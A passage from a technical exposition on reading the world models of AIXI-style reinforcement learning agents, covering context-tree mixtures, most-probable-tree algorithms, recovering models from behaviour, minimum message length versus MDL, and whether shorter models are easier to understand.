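The prediction is the weighted average, 0.6. For a history ending in 10, only the last row changes. Its estimate drops to 1/4, which lowers the prediction to 0.4. An inspector can conclude that the second-to-last bit matters when the last bit is 0, and that only two observations support this.

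The same breakdown works for Pac-Man, but it has 97 to 120 rows for each of the 24 percept bits. An inspector can quickly tell from the weights whether a prediction relies on short or long contexts, but not which bit in a long context changes the prediction. To find that out, the inspector has to compare histories that differ in a single bit.

### Querying the model and reading the search

An inspector can also sample futures from the model, as the planner does, for any history and series of actions. A thousand samples are usually enough to estimate a probability to within about three percentage points. The inspector can compute the exact probability the model gives to the next percept without sampling, by multiplying the predicted probabilities of its bits.

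Querying the model reveals only what the inspector thinks to ask about. The model also predicts futures for histories unlike any the agent has experienced, based on whatever short contexts in them are familiar. The inspector can't tell these predictions from well-founded ones without also checking the counts.

A person can explain a choice more directly from the search tree, which records visit counts and average returns. To see why the agent stood up in Extended Tiger, for example, they can follow the branch for standing up to the door openings below it and compare the average returns there with those for listening again.

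Inspecting the search tree has some practical difficulties. The agent deletes most of the tree after each decision, so the inspector has to save a copy. Each simulation can add a decision node, which means up to 25,000 nodes for one action in Extended Tiger, most of them with very few visits. The averages also include the early simulations, in which the actions were largely random. Finally, the tree contains only the model's predictions, so the inspector has to go back to the counts to find out why the model predicted a large reward.

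### What the bits stand for

A context tree branches on encoded bits in a fixed order, which can scatter a simple rule over many nodes. In Pac-Man, whether the agent receives the penalty for hitting a wall depends on the action and on the walls in the previous observation. The tree for the first reward bit goes backwards through the history and cannot skip irrelevant bits, so it passes the 16 bits of the new observation, the 2 bits of the action and the 8 bits of the previous reward before it reaches the previous observation. To represent the rule exactly, the tree needs separate nodes for the many combinations of those 26 bits that have occurred, and no single node stands for "there is a wall in the way".

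The trees also don't contain a map of the maze. Their 96 bits of context cover fewer than four cycles, so Pac-Man's position affects a prediction only to the extent that the last few observations and actions reveal it.

A person reading the model has to decode even a single number. Veness and colleagues shift all rewards so that none is negative and write them in binary. In Tiger, with a shift of 100, the reward of −1 for listening becomes 99, or 1100011, and each of those seven bits has its own context tree.

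Success in Tiger also depends on a hidden variable, the tiger's location. A person would describe a good player as becoming more certain that the tiger is, say, on the left, but the MC-AIXI agent has no variable for the tiger's location. Its trees condition only on past actions and percepts, including the reports from listening.

A suffix tree can ignore the oldest reports, but it cannot merge sequences that contain the same reports in a different order. The context in Tiger covers eight full cycles. Eight reports of "left" or "right" can form 256 sequences, but these lead to only nine different beliefs about the tiger, because only the number of "left" reports matters. The tree still has to keep separate counts for "left, left, right" and "right, left, left" and learn from experience that they lead to similar results.

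An inspector can still recover the model's belief about where the tiger is by querying the model for the probability of a reward of −100 if the agent opened the left door now. A probability of 0.97 amounts to a 97% belief that the tiger is on the left. But the inspector must already know about the tiger to choose this query, because the concept of a hidden tiger appears nowhere in the trees.

### No single tree is the model

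It would be convenient to pick one suffix tree from the mixture and read that. Bayes' rule gives each tree a posterior share, and the natural candidate is the most probable tree, the one with the largest share. In the 1001 example, the five trees have these shares:

| Leaves | Posterior share | Chance of a 1 after 00 |
|---|---|---|
| Root only | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| 1, 01, 00 | 0.2 | 3/4 |
| 11, 10, 01, 00 | 0.2 | 3/4 |
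| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| 11, 10, 0 | 0.1 | 1/2 |

The most probable tree is the root alone, which ignores context and predicts a 1 with probability 1/2 after any history. The agent predicts a 1 with probability 0.6 after 00 and 0.4 after 10, so someone who read only the most probable tree would get both predictions wrong. The trees that use context have a combined share of 0.6, but it is divided among four trees, each with a smaller share than the root alone.

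An agent can predict with a single model instead of a mixture. BLHT, an algorithm from the late 1990s, also used suffix trees but predicted with the most probable one, so that tree was its model. Veness and colleagues preferred the mixture because it has a much stronger convergence guarantee, but minimum message length, a criterion discussed below, offers a principled reason to keep one model.

### Finding the most probable trees

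The most probable tree is at least easy to find, even among more trees than anyone could list. Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian context trees*, describe an exact algorithm for sequences over any finite alphabet. The binary version, which is all the MC-AIXI agent needs, dates from the 1990s. It follows the CTW recursion but takes the larger of the two terms where CTW adds them:

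$$P_m^n = \begin{cases} P_{KT}(a_n, b_n) & \text{if } n \text{ is at depth } D \\ \max\left\{ \tfrac{1}{2} P_{KT}(a_n, b_n),\; \tfrac{1}{2} P_m^{n0} P_m^{n1} \right\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The algorithm works from the deepest nodes up to the root, then goes back down and cuts the tree wherever stopping gave the larger value. For the history 1001, node 0 gets max{1/16, 1/8} = 1/8, so splitting is better there. Node 1 has no data and gets 1/2. At the root, stopping gives 1/16 and splitting gives 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/32, so the algorithm keeps only the root. Dividing 1/16 by CTW's total of 5/32 gives this tree's exact posterior probability, 0.4.

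To find the $k$ most probable trees, the algorithm keeps a list of the $k$ best subtrees at every node. For binary data and $k = 5$, a node has at most 26 candidates. One is the subtree that stops at that node, and the other 25 each combine one subtree from each of its two children's lists. The algorithm passes the best five up to the parent node. The running time is proportional to the length of the data and to the maximum depth, but it grows faster than linearly with $k$, so the method is practical only for fairly small $k$.

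Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis add a way to draw random trees in proportion to their posterior shares. The method starts at the root and stops there with the probability used above for tracing a prediction, which is 0.4 in the example. Otherwise it adds both children and repeats the procedure at each. From a few thousand such trees, an inspector can estimate, for instance, the total posterior share of trees that use more than the last cycle, without depending on any single tree.

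All of this applies to the MC-AIXI agent's context trees, since they use the same recursion. But the agent's full model combines one suffix tree per percept bit, and a combination's share is the product of its trees' shares. If the most probable tree for each of Pac-Man's 24 percept bits had a share of 0.9, the most probable combination would have a share of only 0.08.

### How concentrated the posterior is on real data

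Kontoyiannis and colleagues applied these algorithms to the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, the song of a bird, the wood pewee, daily changes in the S&P 500 stock index, and the firing of a neuron in a monkey's brain. The share of the most probable tree varied greatly between these sequences.

| Data | Length | Possible symbols | Share of the most probable tree | Combined share of the top trees |
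|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus genome | 29,903 | 4 | 0.963 | 0.9994 (top 3) |
| Birdsong | 1,327 | 3 | 0.124 | 0.199 (top 5) |
| S&P 500 | 22,900 | 7 | 0.017 | below 0.065 (top 5) |
| Neuron | 3,919,361 | 2 | 0.00000002 | below 0.0000001 (top 5) |

A single tree has nearly all of the posterior probability for the genome but almost none for the neuron, even though the neuron's sequence is by far the longest. The maximum depth was 100 for the neuron and 10 for the genome, so the neuron's posterior was spread over vastly more possible trees.

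But the model can still be readable when the share is small. The 50 most probable trees for the neuron are small variations on one pattern, in which the chance of firing depends mainly on the time since the neuron last fired. For the birdsong, the second to fifth most probable trees each differ from the most probable one in a single branch. A person would learn much the same thing from any of these trees.

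The S&P 500 tree is also easy to read. After a change of more than 2%, it uses only that day's change. After a smaller change, it goes further back, up to five trading days. The tree is readable because each symbol has a meaning people already understand, such as "a fall of between 1% and 2%". A tree over the seventh bit of an encoded reward would be much harder to read, however large its posterior share.

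The most probable tree can also mislead on a larger scale than in the 1001 example. Kontoyiannis and colleagues generated a sequence of 1,850 symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one three places back. The most probable tree was again the bare root, with a probability of 35%. Nearly all the remaining 65% went to trees of depth 3, so it was more likely than not that the past mattered.

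More data would settle that case only if the maximum depth is at least 3. Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis show that with a maximum depth of 1 or 2, the posterior for this process concentrates on the bare root. A person inspecting the result would then see a model with a share close to 1 and no sign that it was missing anything. The MC-AIXI agent can have the same problem, because people choose its context depth by hand.

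The encoding of percepts can also keep the posterior from concentrating on one tree. The theorem that it eventually does so assumes that every string of symbols up to a certain length can occur, but Tiger uses only three of the 128 possible 7-bit reward codes, so many contexts never occur. If a node has no data and is not at the maximum depth, stopping and splitting remain equally probable there, so each such leaf halves a tree's share. A tree that must split on ten bits that never vary to reach an informative one has ten such leaves, and its share cannot exceed 1/1,024. Many other trees make the same predictions for everything that actually happens. An inspector should therefore group trees by what they predict instead of relying on the share of any one tree.

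### Inferring a world model from behaviour

Veness and colleagues relied on watching their Pac-Man agent play to describe what it had learned. This could not explain why the agent failed to hunt ghosts after eating a power pill. It may have had no reward for doing so, or it may not have learned that the pill makes ghosts harmless. An inspector could help separate these explanations by giving the stored model two histories with a ghost in view, identical except for whether a power pill is active, and comparing the predicted chance of losing 50 points.

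Some agents have no stored model to query. For these, a person can learn much more from behaviour by choosing the agent's tasks carefully. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent determines an approximate model of its environment. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
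- The agent sees the full state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- The agent accepts goals as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach state A, then state B", or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible, where $\delta$ is the failure rate.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate recovered from the agent's behaviour. Then, for $n > 1$,

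$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The recovery procedure offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A capable agent pursues the one that is more likely to succeed, so its action reveals which one that is. For example, suppose the agent must try an action 50 times and can aim for either at most $k$ arrivals in state B or more than $k$. If its preference switches from "more" to "at most" when $k$ reaches 15, the action probably leads to B about 15 times in 50, so $\hat{P}$ is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a full table of transition probabilities. The procedure uses only the agent's choices and requires no access to its internal workings.

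For $P = 0.5$, $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11. With goals of 1,000 steps, it is at most 0.024. Long goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has the same bound of 0.11 when its goals are about 440 steps long. Rare events are harder to recover. If $P = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound at 50 steps is 0.021, about twice $P$, so the recovered model may leave out a rare accident. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve with its next step, Richens and colleagues prove that its behaviour gives no information about the transition probabilities.

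They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. Even so, the recovered probabilities were close to the true ones on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem concerns the true environment, but an inspector often wants to know what the agent believes, especially where those beliefs are wrong. In a variant by Richens and colleagues, the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, with the same error bound, if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. This variant makes the stronger assumption that the agent has a model and plans well with it.

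Neither version of the theorem applies to the MC-AIXI agent, which maximises one reward signal and doesn't accept goals. Someone could rewrite its planner to pursue other goals, but anyone with that much access could read the probabilities from the context trees. Kim and Lee's model-free agent would be a more natural candidate, but the theorem doesn't cover it either, because it too learns to predict a single kind of reward.

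A person who recovered the table would still have to make sense of it, and its size is also an obstacle. The table for the test environment already has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries, and Pac-Man has about $10^{60}$ states.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that cannot see the full state. The goals are still defined over the true states, though. If the goals refer only to observations, recovery can fail. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best behaviour doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so they can't be recovered from it. The 1d-maze and the 4 × 4 grid come close to this case, since only the reward distinguishes one cell from the others.

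## What changes if the agent must state one model in the shortest message?

Minimum message length (MML) is a rule for choosing a single model from data, so an agent that followed it would have one model to show. The computer scientist Chris Wallace and his colleagues developed it from 1968 on. One of their papers, *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*, treats an explanation of data as a two-part message that begins by stating a hypothesis. *Estimation and Inference by Compact Coding* (Wallace and Freeman, 1987) describes the second part, which states the data in the code that would be most efficient if the hypothesis were true. MML selects the hypothesis that makes the whole message shortest.

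An efficient code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on something with probability $p$, so a message that states hypothesis $H$ and then data $D$ has the length

$$-\log_2 P(H) - \log_2 P(D \mid H)$$

A complicated hypothesis takes many bits to state, and one that predicts the data poorly leaves many bits of data to spell out. The two lengths add up to $-\log_2$ of the joint probability of the hypothesis $H$ and the data $D$. By Bayes' rule, the hypothesis with the shortest message therefore has the highest posterior probability. Each bit of difference doubles the odds, so a model whose message is 10 bits shorter than another's is 1,024 times as probable.

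The first term already appears in the priors of the agents from the earlier sections, as $K(\rho)$ for AIXI and as the length of the tree's code for the MC-AIXI agent.

### How precisely to state a number

Many models contain adjustable numbers, such as the probabilities at the leaves of a suffix tree. A message could give such a probability as 0.2, 0.21 or 0.2134, and every extra digit makes it longer. Wallace (1996), in *False Oracles and SMML Estimators*, worked out the best precision for a simple case. Someone measures an unknown quantity once, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a grid of possible values with spacing $s$, and the sender states the grid value closest to the measurement. With a coarse grid, stating a value takes fewer bits, but the value fits the measurement less well, so the data take more. Compared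 with a code that averages over all possible values, the message is longer by an average of

$$\log_2 \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}{s} + \frac{s^2}{24\sigma^2} \log_2 e$$

bits. This is smallest at $s = \sqrt{12}\,\sigma$, or about 3.5 standard deviations, where the excess is a quarter of a bit. Half that spacing would raise the excess to 0.71 bits, and double the spacing would raise it to 1.42.

The best grid is coarse. If ones followed a context in 20% of 50 cases, the standard deviation of that share is about 0.057, and the same rule gives a grid spacing of about 0.2, so the message could convey little more than "about one in five". Four times as much data would halve the standard deviation, which doubles the number of grid values and adds one bit. With $n$ observations, each number therefore takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, plus a constant. The same half-logarithm limits how fast context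 trees can learn.

The choice of precision also distinguishes MML from taking the peak of the posterior density. Suppose the data at a leaf are four ones and one zero. With the prior behind the KT estimate, the posterior density of the probability $\theta$ of a one peaks at 0.875. If a statistician describes the same leaf by an angle $\varphi$, with $\theta = \sin^2 \varphi$, the density of $\varphi$ peaks where $\theta$ is 0.8. The "most probable" value has changed even though the beliefs are the same. A density gives only a height, and *MML View*, an introductory page, explains that MML also requires a choice of width for each hypothesis that can be stated. Height times width is a probability, which doesn't depend on whether the leaf is described by $\theta$ or $\varphi$.

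Wallace defended the resulting estimates by comparing them with the answers of an imagined oracle that always gives the true value. He called an estimator a "false oracle" if no fair test, based only on the data and the two answers, could be expected to favor the oracle. A random draw from the posterior distribution meets this definition exactly. Wallace argued that MML estimates come close to meeting it over a long series of problems, even when each problem has little data.

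### Rissanen's minimum description length

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen published a closely related method, minimum description length (MDL), in 1978, ten years after MML began. Both methods judge models by how well they compress the data, and on many problems they give almost the same answer. Wallace and Dowe (1999) explain in *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* that MML selects a fully specified model, including its parameter values, whereas MDL selects a class of models, such as "all suffix trees of this shape". MML also uses a Bayesian prior, while MDL tries to do without a prior that expresses beliefs.

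The technique Rissanen called complete coding shows why this matters. Once the receiver has read the estimate, they know that the sender preferred it to all others. This rules out many possible data sets, so the sender can use shorter codes for the rest. Wallace and Dowe showed that, as a result, a finer grid is never worse. Halving the grid spacing adds one bit to the estimate, but it also rules out about half of the remaining data sets, which saves at least one bit. At the limit, the estimate merely labels a group of data sets, and its numerical value no longer affects the message length. The length is still a good measure of how well the class fits, but it gives no reason to believe the estimate.

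Rissanen objected that MML's messages are longer than necessary. Wallace and Dowe agreed, explaining that the messages also convey the estimates, which the data alone don't determine. The excess is small. For 1,000 trials with an unknown chance of success, it is about a quarter of a bit on average and never more than 1.65 bits.

They objected in turn that it is not always clear how to divide models into classes. If the classes are polynomials of a given degree, $x^{23}$ is simpler than $x^{32}$, but if they are polynomials that take a given number of steps to compute, $x^{32}$ is simpler, because it takes only five squarings. Some versions of MDL also divide by a total over all the data that could have occurred. Suppose an experiment ends after 100 successes or 3,000 trials, and the 100th success comes at trial 469. If the experimenters then learn that their equipment would have broken down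 after 500 trials, the complexity of their result changes considerably, even though the observed trials are the same.

A model class without parameter values would be an incomplete answer for someone who wants to read a world model. The difference is modest for context trees, because the agent stores the counts at every leaf anyway. The most probable tree from the previous section is a selected class, since its score averages over all possible leaf probabilities. The names also overlap in practice. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, use "MDL" for a rule that picks one complete model under any prior, and they acknowledge that "maximum a posteriori" would be more precise.

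### Explaining and predicting

In Wallace and Dowe's view, choosing one model does a different job from AIXI's mixture, which discards a model only if the data rule it out. In *Rejoinder*, published the same year in reply to their critics, they distinguish prediction from inductive inference. Prediction yields probabilities for future data without committing to a model, and those probabilities often match none of the models, just as the mixture's 0.6 in the 1001 example matched none of the trees. Solomonoff's method is for prediction. Inductive inference aims at a general statement about the process that produced the data, and MML is a method for finding one.

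Wallace and Dowe illustrate the difference with theories of molecular bonds. A chemist could in principle work with a weighted average of competing theories, but the average would be too cumbersome for all but the simplest deductions. They still recommend averaging for prediction, especially if two very different models have messages of almost the same length. MML's advocates therefore would not want an agent to forecast with one model when the evidence barely favors it over another.

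### When the evidence is close

The difference between two models' message lengths shows how close the evidence is. Suppose an agent has seen 100 bits, half of them after a 0 and half after a 1. Ones made up 80% of the bits in one context and 20% in the other. With a maximum depth of 1, there are only two suffix trees, one that ignores context and one that splits on the previous bit. The table gives each tree's approximate message length in bits, both for these data and for 10 bits in the same proportions. The lengths include $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for each leaf's probability and omit constants.

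| Part of the message | 100 bits, no context | 100 bits, one split | 10 bits, no context | 10 bits, one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the tree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaf probabilities | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Data | 100 | 72.2 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Total | 104.3 | 78.8 | 12.7 | 10.5 |

The data contain equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the tree without context cannot compress them at all. The split tree needs only 0.72 bits for each bit of data, but its message must also include two probabilities. With 100 bits of data, that message is still about 25 bits shorter, which makes the split tree more than 30 million times as probable.

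With 10 bits of data, the gap is only about 2 bits. An exact calculation with KT estimates gives 1.6 bits, or odds of about 3 to 1, so the split tree has a posterior share of 0.76. But if the maximum depth were 2 or more, the split tree's code would be two bits longer, and the tree without context would be slightly more probable than the split tree.

At a maximum depth of 1, an agent that kept only the split tree would predict a 1 with probability 0.75 in the context where ones are common. The mixture gives 0.69 because it also includes the tree without the split, in which the context makes no difference.

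The posterior share also measures how much compression the agent loses by keeping one model. The best model's share is its fraction of the mixture's probability for the data, so its message is longer than the mixture's by exactly $-\log_2$ of that share. For a share of 0.76, this is 0.4 bits. For the neuron recording in the previous section, where the best tree's share was 0.00000002, it is about 26 bits, which is trivial for a sequence of 3.9 million symbols. But this calculation assumes that someone picks the model after seeing all the data, whereas an agent has to predict before the data arrive.

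### How badly a single model can predict

Poland and Hutter studied a forecaster that repeatedly picks the best model so far and predicts with it. They assumed a countable list of models that includes the true one, whose prior weight is $w$. The total expected squared error is then at most $\ln(1/w)$ for a mixture of all the models and $21/w$ for this forecaster. A second forecaster finds the best explanation of each possible next symbol separately and compares them. After normalisation, its bound is $1/w + \ln(1/w)$. If stating the true model takes 20 bits, the bounds are about 14 for the mixture, 22 million for the first forecaster and 1 million for the second.

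These are only upper limits, but Poland and Hutter show that the total error can grow in proportion to $1/w$. Their example amounts to a machine that works in every cycle and a forecaster with 1,000 equally weighted models. In one model the machine always works, and in each of the others it breaks down for good at a different cycle from 1 to 999.

At each of these cycles, the careful forecaster compares the best explanation for a breakdown now with the best explanation for the machine continuing to work. Both have the same weight, so it puts the chance of a breakdown at 50%, 999 times in a row. Its total squared error is about 500. The mixture accounts for the hundreds of models that predict the machine will keep working and the single model that predicts a breakdown now. It starts with a breakdown probability of 1/1,000, and its total error is about 1.3.

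The error is large here because many models agree about the past, disagree sharply about the next percept, and have messages as short as the true model's. If the model in which the machine always works had a clearly shorter description than its rivals, a forecaster that chose the shortest message would pick it immediately and never be wrong. An agent faces this problem when something in its world could change at many different times, none simpler to describe than the others.

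A large total error sometimes does little harm. In another example, the true model is a fair coin, and its rivals are coins with slightly different biases. The total error again grows in proportion to $1/w$, but it is spread over an enormous number of cycles, and the error in any one cycle soon becomes small. Poland and Hutter call this tolerable in practice and cite proofs that it always happens for independent data from a fixed source if the prior weights fall off fast enough. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* adds that, for models with continuous parameters, a single model can learn as fast as the mixture under such conditions.

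The leaves of a suffix tree resemble biased coins, so context trees probably belong to the milder case. But an agent's percepts are not independent, and in 2005 Poland and Hutter described the extension beyond independent data as an open problem. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* advises anyone who uses a single model to choose the model class and prior carefully, whereas the mixture also works with unfavourable classes but takes more computation. For context trees, however, computing the mixture with CTW takes about as much work as searching for the best tree.

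An inspector would also want the best model to stay the same. Poland and Hutter construct cases in which two models alternate in first place forever, although both make increasingly accurate predictions. An inspector who sees the best model change therefore can't conclude that the agent has learned something new. Poland and Hutter prove that the choice eventually settles if, under every model, successive symbols are independent and each symbol's probability is either zero or at least some fixed positive number.

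### Acting on the best model alone

Relying on a single model can do more harm in an agent than in a forecaster, because the agent's actions determine what it sees. In the three-program example from the first section, the 2-bit program is the most probable, with a share of 4/7. It predicts no reward from R, so an agent that plans with this program alone takes L at every horizon. The agent learns nothing from taking L, so it never tries R.

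With 100 cycles left, AIXI's expected total reward is about 128 if it starts with R and 100 if it starts with L. The agent with one model misses this advantage because it plans as if its model were certain. If the model already determines R's reward, the agent can't expect to learn anything by trying R.

Thompson sampling also plans with one model at a time, but it draws that model at random. It would pick the 3-bit program with probability 2/7 and so try R after three or four draws on average. An agent that plans with one model can therefore still explore, provided that it doesn't always use the most probable one.

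Aslanides and colleagues included an MDL agent, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter had proposed in 2011, in AIXIjs, their open-source software for experiments with AIXI and its variants. In each cycle, the agent selects the environment model

$$\sigma = \arg\min_{\nu} \Big[ K(\nu) - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{t} \log \nu(x_k \mid h_k) \Big]$$

and takes the action that is best if $\sigma$ is true. Here $h_k$ is the history before percept $x_k$, including the latest action. With $\lambda = 1$ and logarithms to base 2, the bracket is the length of the two-part message. A larger $\lambda$ gives more importance to fitting the data and less to simplicity.

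The grid mazes in AIXIjs contain a dispenser that looks like an empty tile and gives a reward of 100 with a fixed probability whenever the agent stands on it. In one model class, the agent knows the maze but not the dispenser's location, and each possible location has its own model. The MDL agent walks to the tile where its current model places the dispenser. If the dispenser always gives a reward, one cycle without a reward refutes the model, and the agent moves on to the next one. If the dispenser gives a reward three times out of four, each cycle without one adds 2 bits to that model's message. After five such cycles, the agent switches to another model even if that model's description is 9 bits longer.

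The sum in the formula is essential here because an agent that kept only the simplest model not yet ruled out would stay at the wrong tile forever. No number of failures in a row can rule out a model in which the dispenser works only sometimes.

The MDL agent searches the maze because its current model predicts a reward that the agent can go and check. The agent in the three-program example never tries R, because its model is right about everything the agent does and wrong only about what it avoids. Aslanides and colleagues state that the selected model converges to the true one if the true one is on the list. The three-program example shows that this can't hold in general for models that differ only in the results of actions the agent never takes.

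### Selecting a description of the state

Hutter's feature reinforcement learning uses code length to select a function $\phi$, which is smaller than a complete world model. The function reduces the history $h_t$ to a state $s_t$, a summary of what matters for the future. In *Tiger*, for example, the state could be the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports since the agent last opened a door. Unlike a suffix tree, this summary ignores the order of the reports, and a person can read it at a glance.

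*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* gives Hutter's criterion as

$$\text{Cost}(\phi) = CL(s_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) + CL(r_{1:n} \mid s_{1:n}, a_{1:n}) + CL(\phi)$$

where $CL$ is code length, $s_{1:n}$ is the sequence of states, and $a_{1:n}$ and $r_{1:n}$ are the actions and rewards. A good summary has a short description, changes in predictable ways and makes the rewards predictable. A summary that leaves out too much makes the rewards expensive to encode, while one that keeps every detail of the history makes the states expensive.

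The criterion gives equal weight to predicting states and predicting rewards, which can lead to a poor choice of $\phi$. For example, suppose a lamp is on in a random half of all cycles, and an agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the lamp. If the state includes the lamp, encoding the states takes one bit per cycle and encoding the rewards takes none. Leaving the lamp out moves that bit from the states to the rewards. The total is the same, so the criterion selects the $\phi$ with the shorter description, which ignores the lamp. An agent that uses it earns only half as much as one that takes the lamp into account.

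"A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions" therefore drops the first term and keeps only the code lengths of the rewards and of $\phi$. Its agent uses this criterion to help choose features for its context-tree mixture. A person can read the selected features as a single list, but the predictions still come from an average over many trees.

### Predicting with the mixture and showing one model

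An agent could follow Wallace and Dowe's division of labour more directly by using the full mixture to predict and plan, and showing people the best single model with its posterior share. This is easy to add for context trees because both calculations use the same counts, and it would not change the agent's behaviour.

A reader can use the share to judge how far to trust the displayed model as a description of the agent. If the model has a share of $s$, the other models together have $1-s$, so the probability the model assigns to any future event can differ from the mixture's by at most $1-s$. The best tree for the virus genome in the previous section had a share of 0.963, so its predicted probabilities could be off by at most 0.037. For a Pac-Man model with a share of 0.08, the limit would be 0.92, which is almost no guarantee.

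A model with a small probability can still determine what the agent does. In the three-program example at horizon 3, the display would show only the 2-bit program and its share of 4/7. That program predicts no reward for R, but the agent would choose R because of the 3-bit program, which the display leaves out. From the share, the reader could tell that other models matter, but not what they predict.

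A better display would group models by their predictions for the actions under consideration and show the two most probable groups. Here it would show that L is certain to give a reward of 1, while R gives 0 with probability 5/7 and 2 with probability 2/7. This explains why AIXI tries R, and the grouping also merges the equivalent 2-bit and 4-bit programs. With millions of trees, it is harder to find the groups that matter for a decision, but sampling trees from the posterior would reveal any group with a substantial share. A small sample could still miss a rare prediction of a very large loss or gain that changes the agent's choice.

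## Is the shortest model also the easiest to understand?

An agent that follows minimum message length (MML) gives us a single model to inspect, and MML favours short models. Short models are often clear, but many short texts are hard to understand, and some clear explanations are long.

### The case for short models

A length criterion favours models that encode a rule once and apply it everywhere. A model of a maze could list the penalty for hitting each wall separately, or it could encode a single rule that hitting any wall deducts 10 points. The second version is shorter and is also how a person would explain the maze. The Pac-Man agent's suffix trees cannot encode the rule in a single place.

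A short model also leaves out distinctions that make no difference to prediction. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, use the example of a robot that handles a deck of cards but sees only the colour of the top one. Suppose the deck has 13 different cards, six of them red, and the robot can either shuffle or move the top card to the bottom. The cards can be in 6.2 billion orders but only 1,716 colour patterns. A model that tracks only the colours makes the same predictions as one that tracks every card, and its reader can ignore suits and numbers.

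Finally, there is less to read. Nobody can go through millions of tree nodes, but anyone can at least attempt a page of rules.

### Compressing a grid world

*An introduction to modular induction*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is an attempt to turn this case into a method. Its author wants world models with parts that people can recognise, partly so that they could state an AI's goals in terms of those parts. The author thinks that searching for the shortest Turing machine would not produce such parts, and that searching for Python programs instead would hardly help.

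The worked example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. In each generation, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Some patterns never change, such as the beehive, a ring of six live cells in a 4 × 3 rectangle.

The method stores a repeated pattern once, as a prototype, and replaces each copy with a pointer to it. Prototypes can contain pointers to simpler prototypes, and the top one describes the whole grid. A brute-force search tries every way of writing the grid in this format and keeps the smallest file.

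A 64 × 64 grid containing only 20 beehives gives a rough idea of the saving. Storing one bit per cell takes 4,096 bits. Listing the positions of the 120 live cells, at 12 bits each, takes 1,440. Storing a beehive prototype takes about 20 bits (12 for its cells and 8 for its width and height), and listing the 20 beehive positions takes another 240, for a total of about 260. The smallest file is also the clearest, since it amounts to "a beehive at each of these 20 places".

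The author thought that this method might work for unchanging patterns but did not run it. It finds only exact copies, so it cannot recognise, for example, that the four ways to attach a tail to a beehive are variants of one thing. It would fail completely with oak trees, which are not alike atom by atom.

### Why stronger compression can remove the parts

To find inexact copies, the author turned to Kolmogorov complexity. Let $K(I \mid P)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $I$ when it receives $P$ as input. This is small if $I$ resembles $P$ in any way that a program can exploit. A category with prototype $P$ and instances $I_1, I_2, \ldots$ then costs

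$$K(P) + \sum_i \big[ K(I_i \mid P) + c_i \big]$$

bits, where $c_i$ covers details such as the position of instance $i$.

The shortest description has a single category, with the entire world as both its prototype and its only instance, and therefore has no visible parts. Producing the world from a copy of itself takes almost no code, so the total length is about $K(\text{world})$. Dividing the world into more categories cannot shorten the description significantly, because one program for everything can share code at least as well as several separate programs can.

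A reader of the post replied that the parts would still be there, though hidden. A program that described a forest without reusing its code for trees would not be the shortest, so anyone who looked closely enough at the shortest program should find something that works like repeated calls to the same functions. The reader also pointed to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use with some success to find recognisable concepts inside language models.

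A very short program has to reuse code, but the reused pieces need not match anything that people have a word for. The shortest program might produce a tree with one routine that it also uses for river deltas and another that it also uses for sponges, so no part of it would stand for a tree.

The author's next attempt forces the parts to be small. Each concept is now a function $\Gamma_i$ that generates instances. With no input, an oak-leaf function returns an average leaf, and longer inputs produce more unusual leaves. A function can call any function below it in a hierarchy, and what it adds to those functions must stay below a limit $\theta$:

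$$K(\Gamma_i \mid \Gamma_0, \ldots, \Gamma_{i-1}) < \theta$$

The total is the sum of these lengths plus the length of the input that makes the top function generate the world. The author compares $\theta$ to a limit on human understanding. People can understand how an aeroplane flies using intermediate ideas such as lift, but not by tracking the airflow around the whole plane at once.

This version has a loophole because a function could be an interpreter for a programming language. Its input could then be a program of any length, including the single large program that the limit was supposed to prevent. A low enough $\theta$ would keep any single function from containing an interpreter, but several small functions could still form one together. Limiting the inputs too would make it impossible to describe a complicated object that doesn't divide into simpler parts. The author also had no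 way to choose $\theta$, and concluded that modular induction is "not solved yet". The author tentatively suggests looking for ways to discard uninteresting detail instead of compressing everything.

### Length depends on the language

The language used to describe two models can determine which one is shorter. For example, the rule "repeat the bit from ten places back" is short as a program but very long as a suffix tree.

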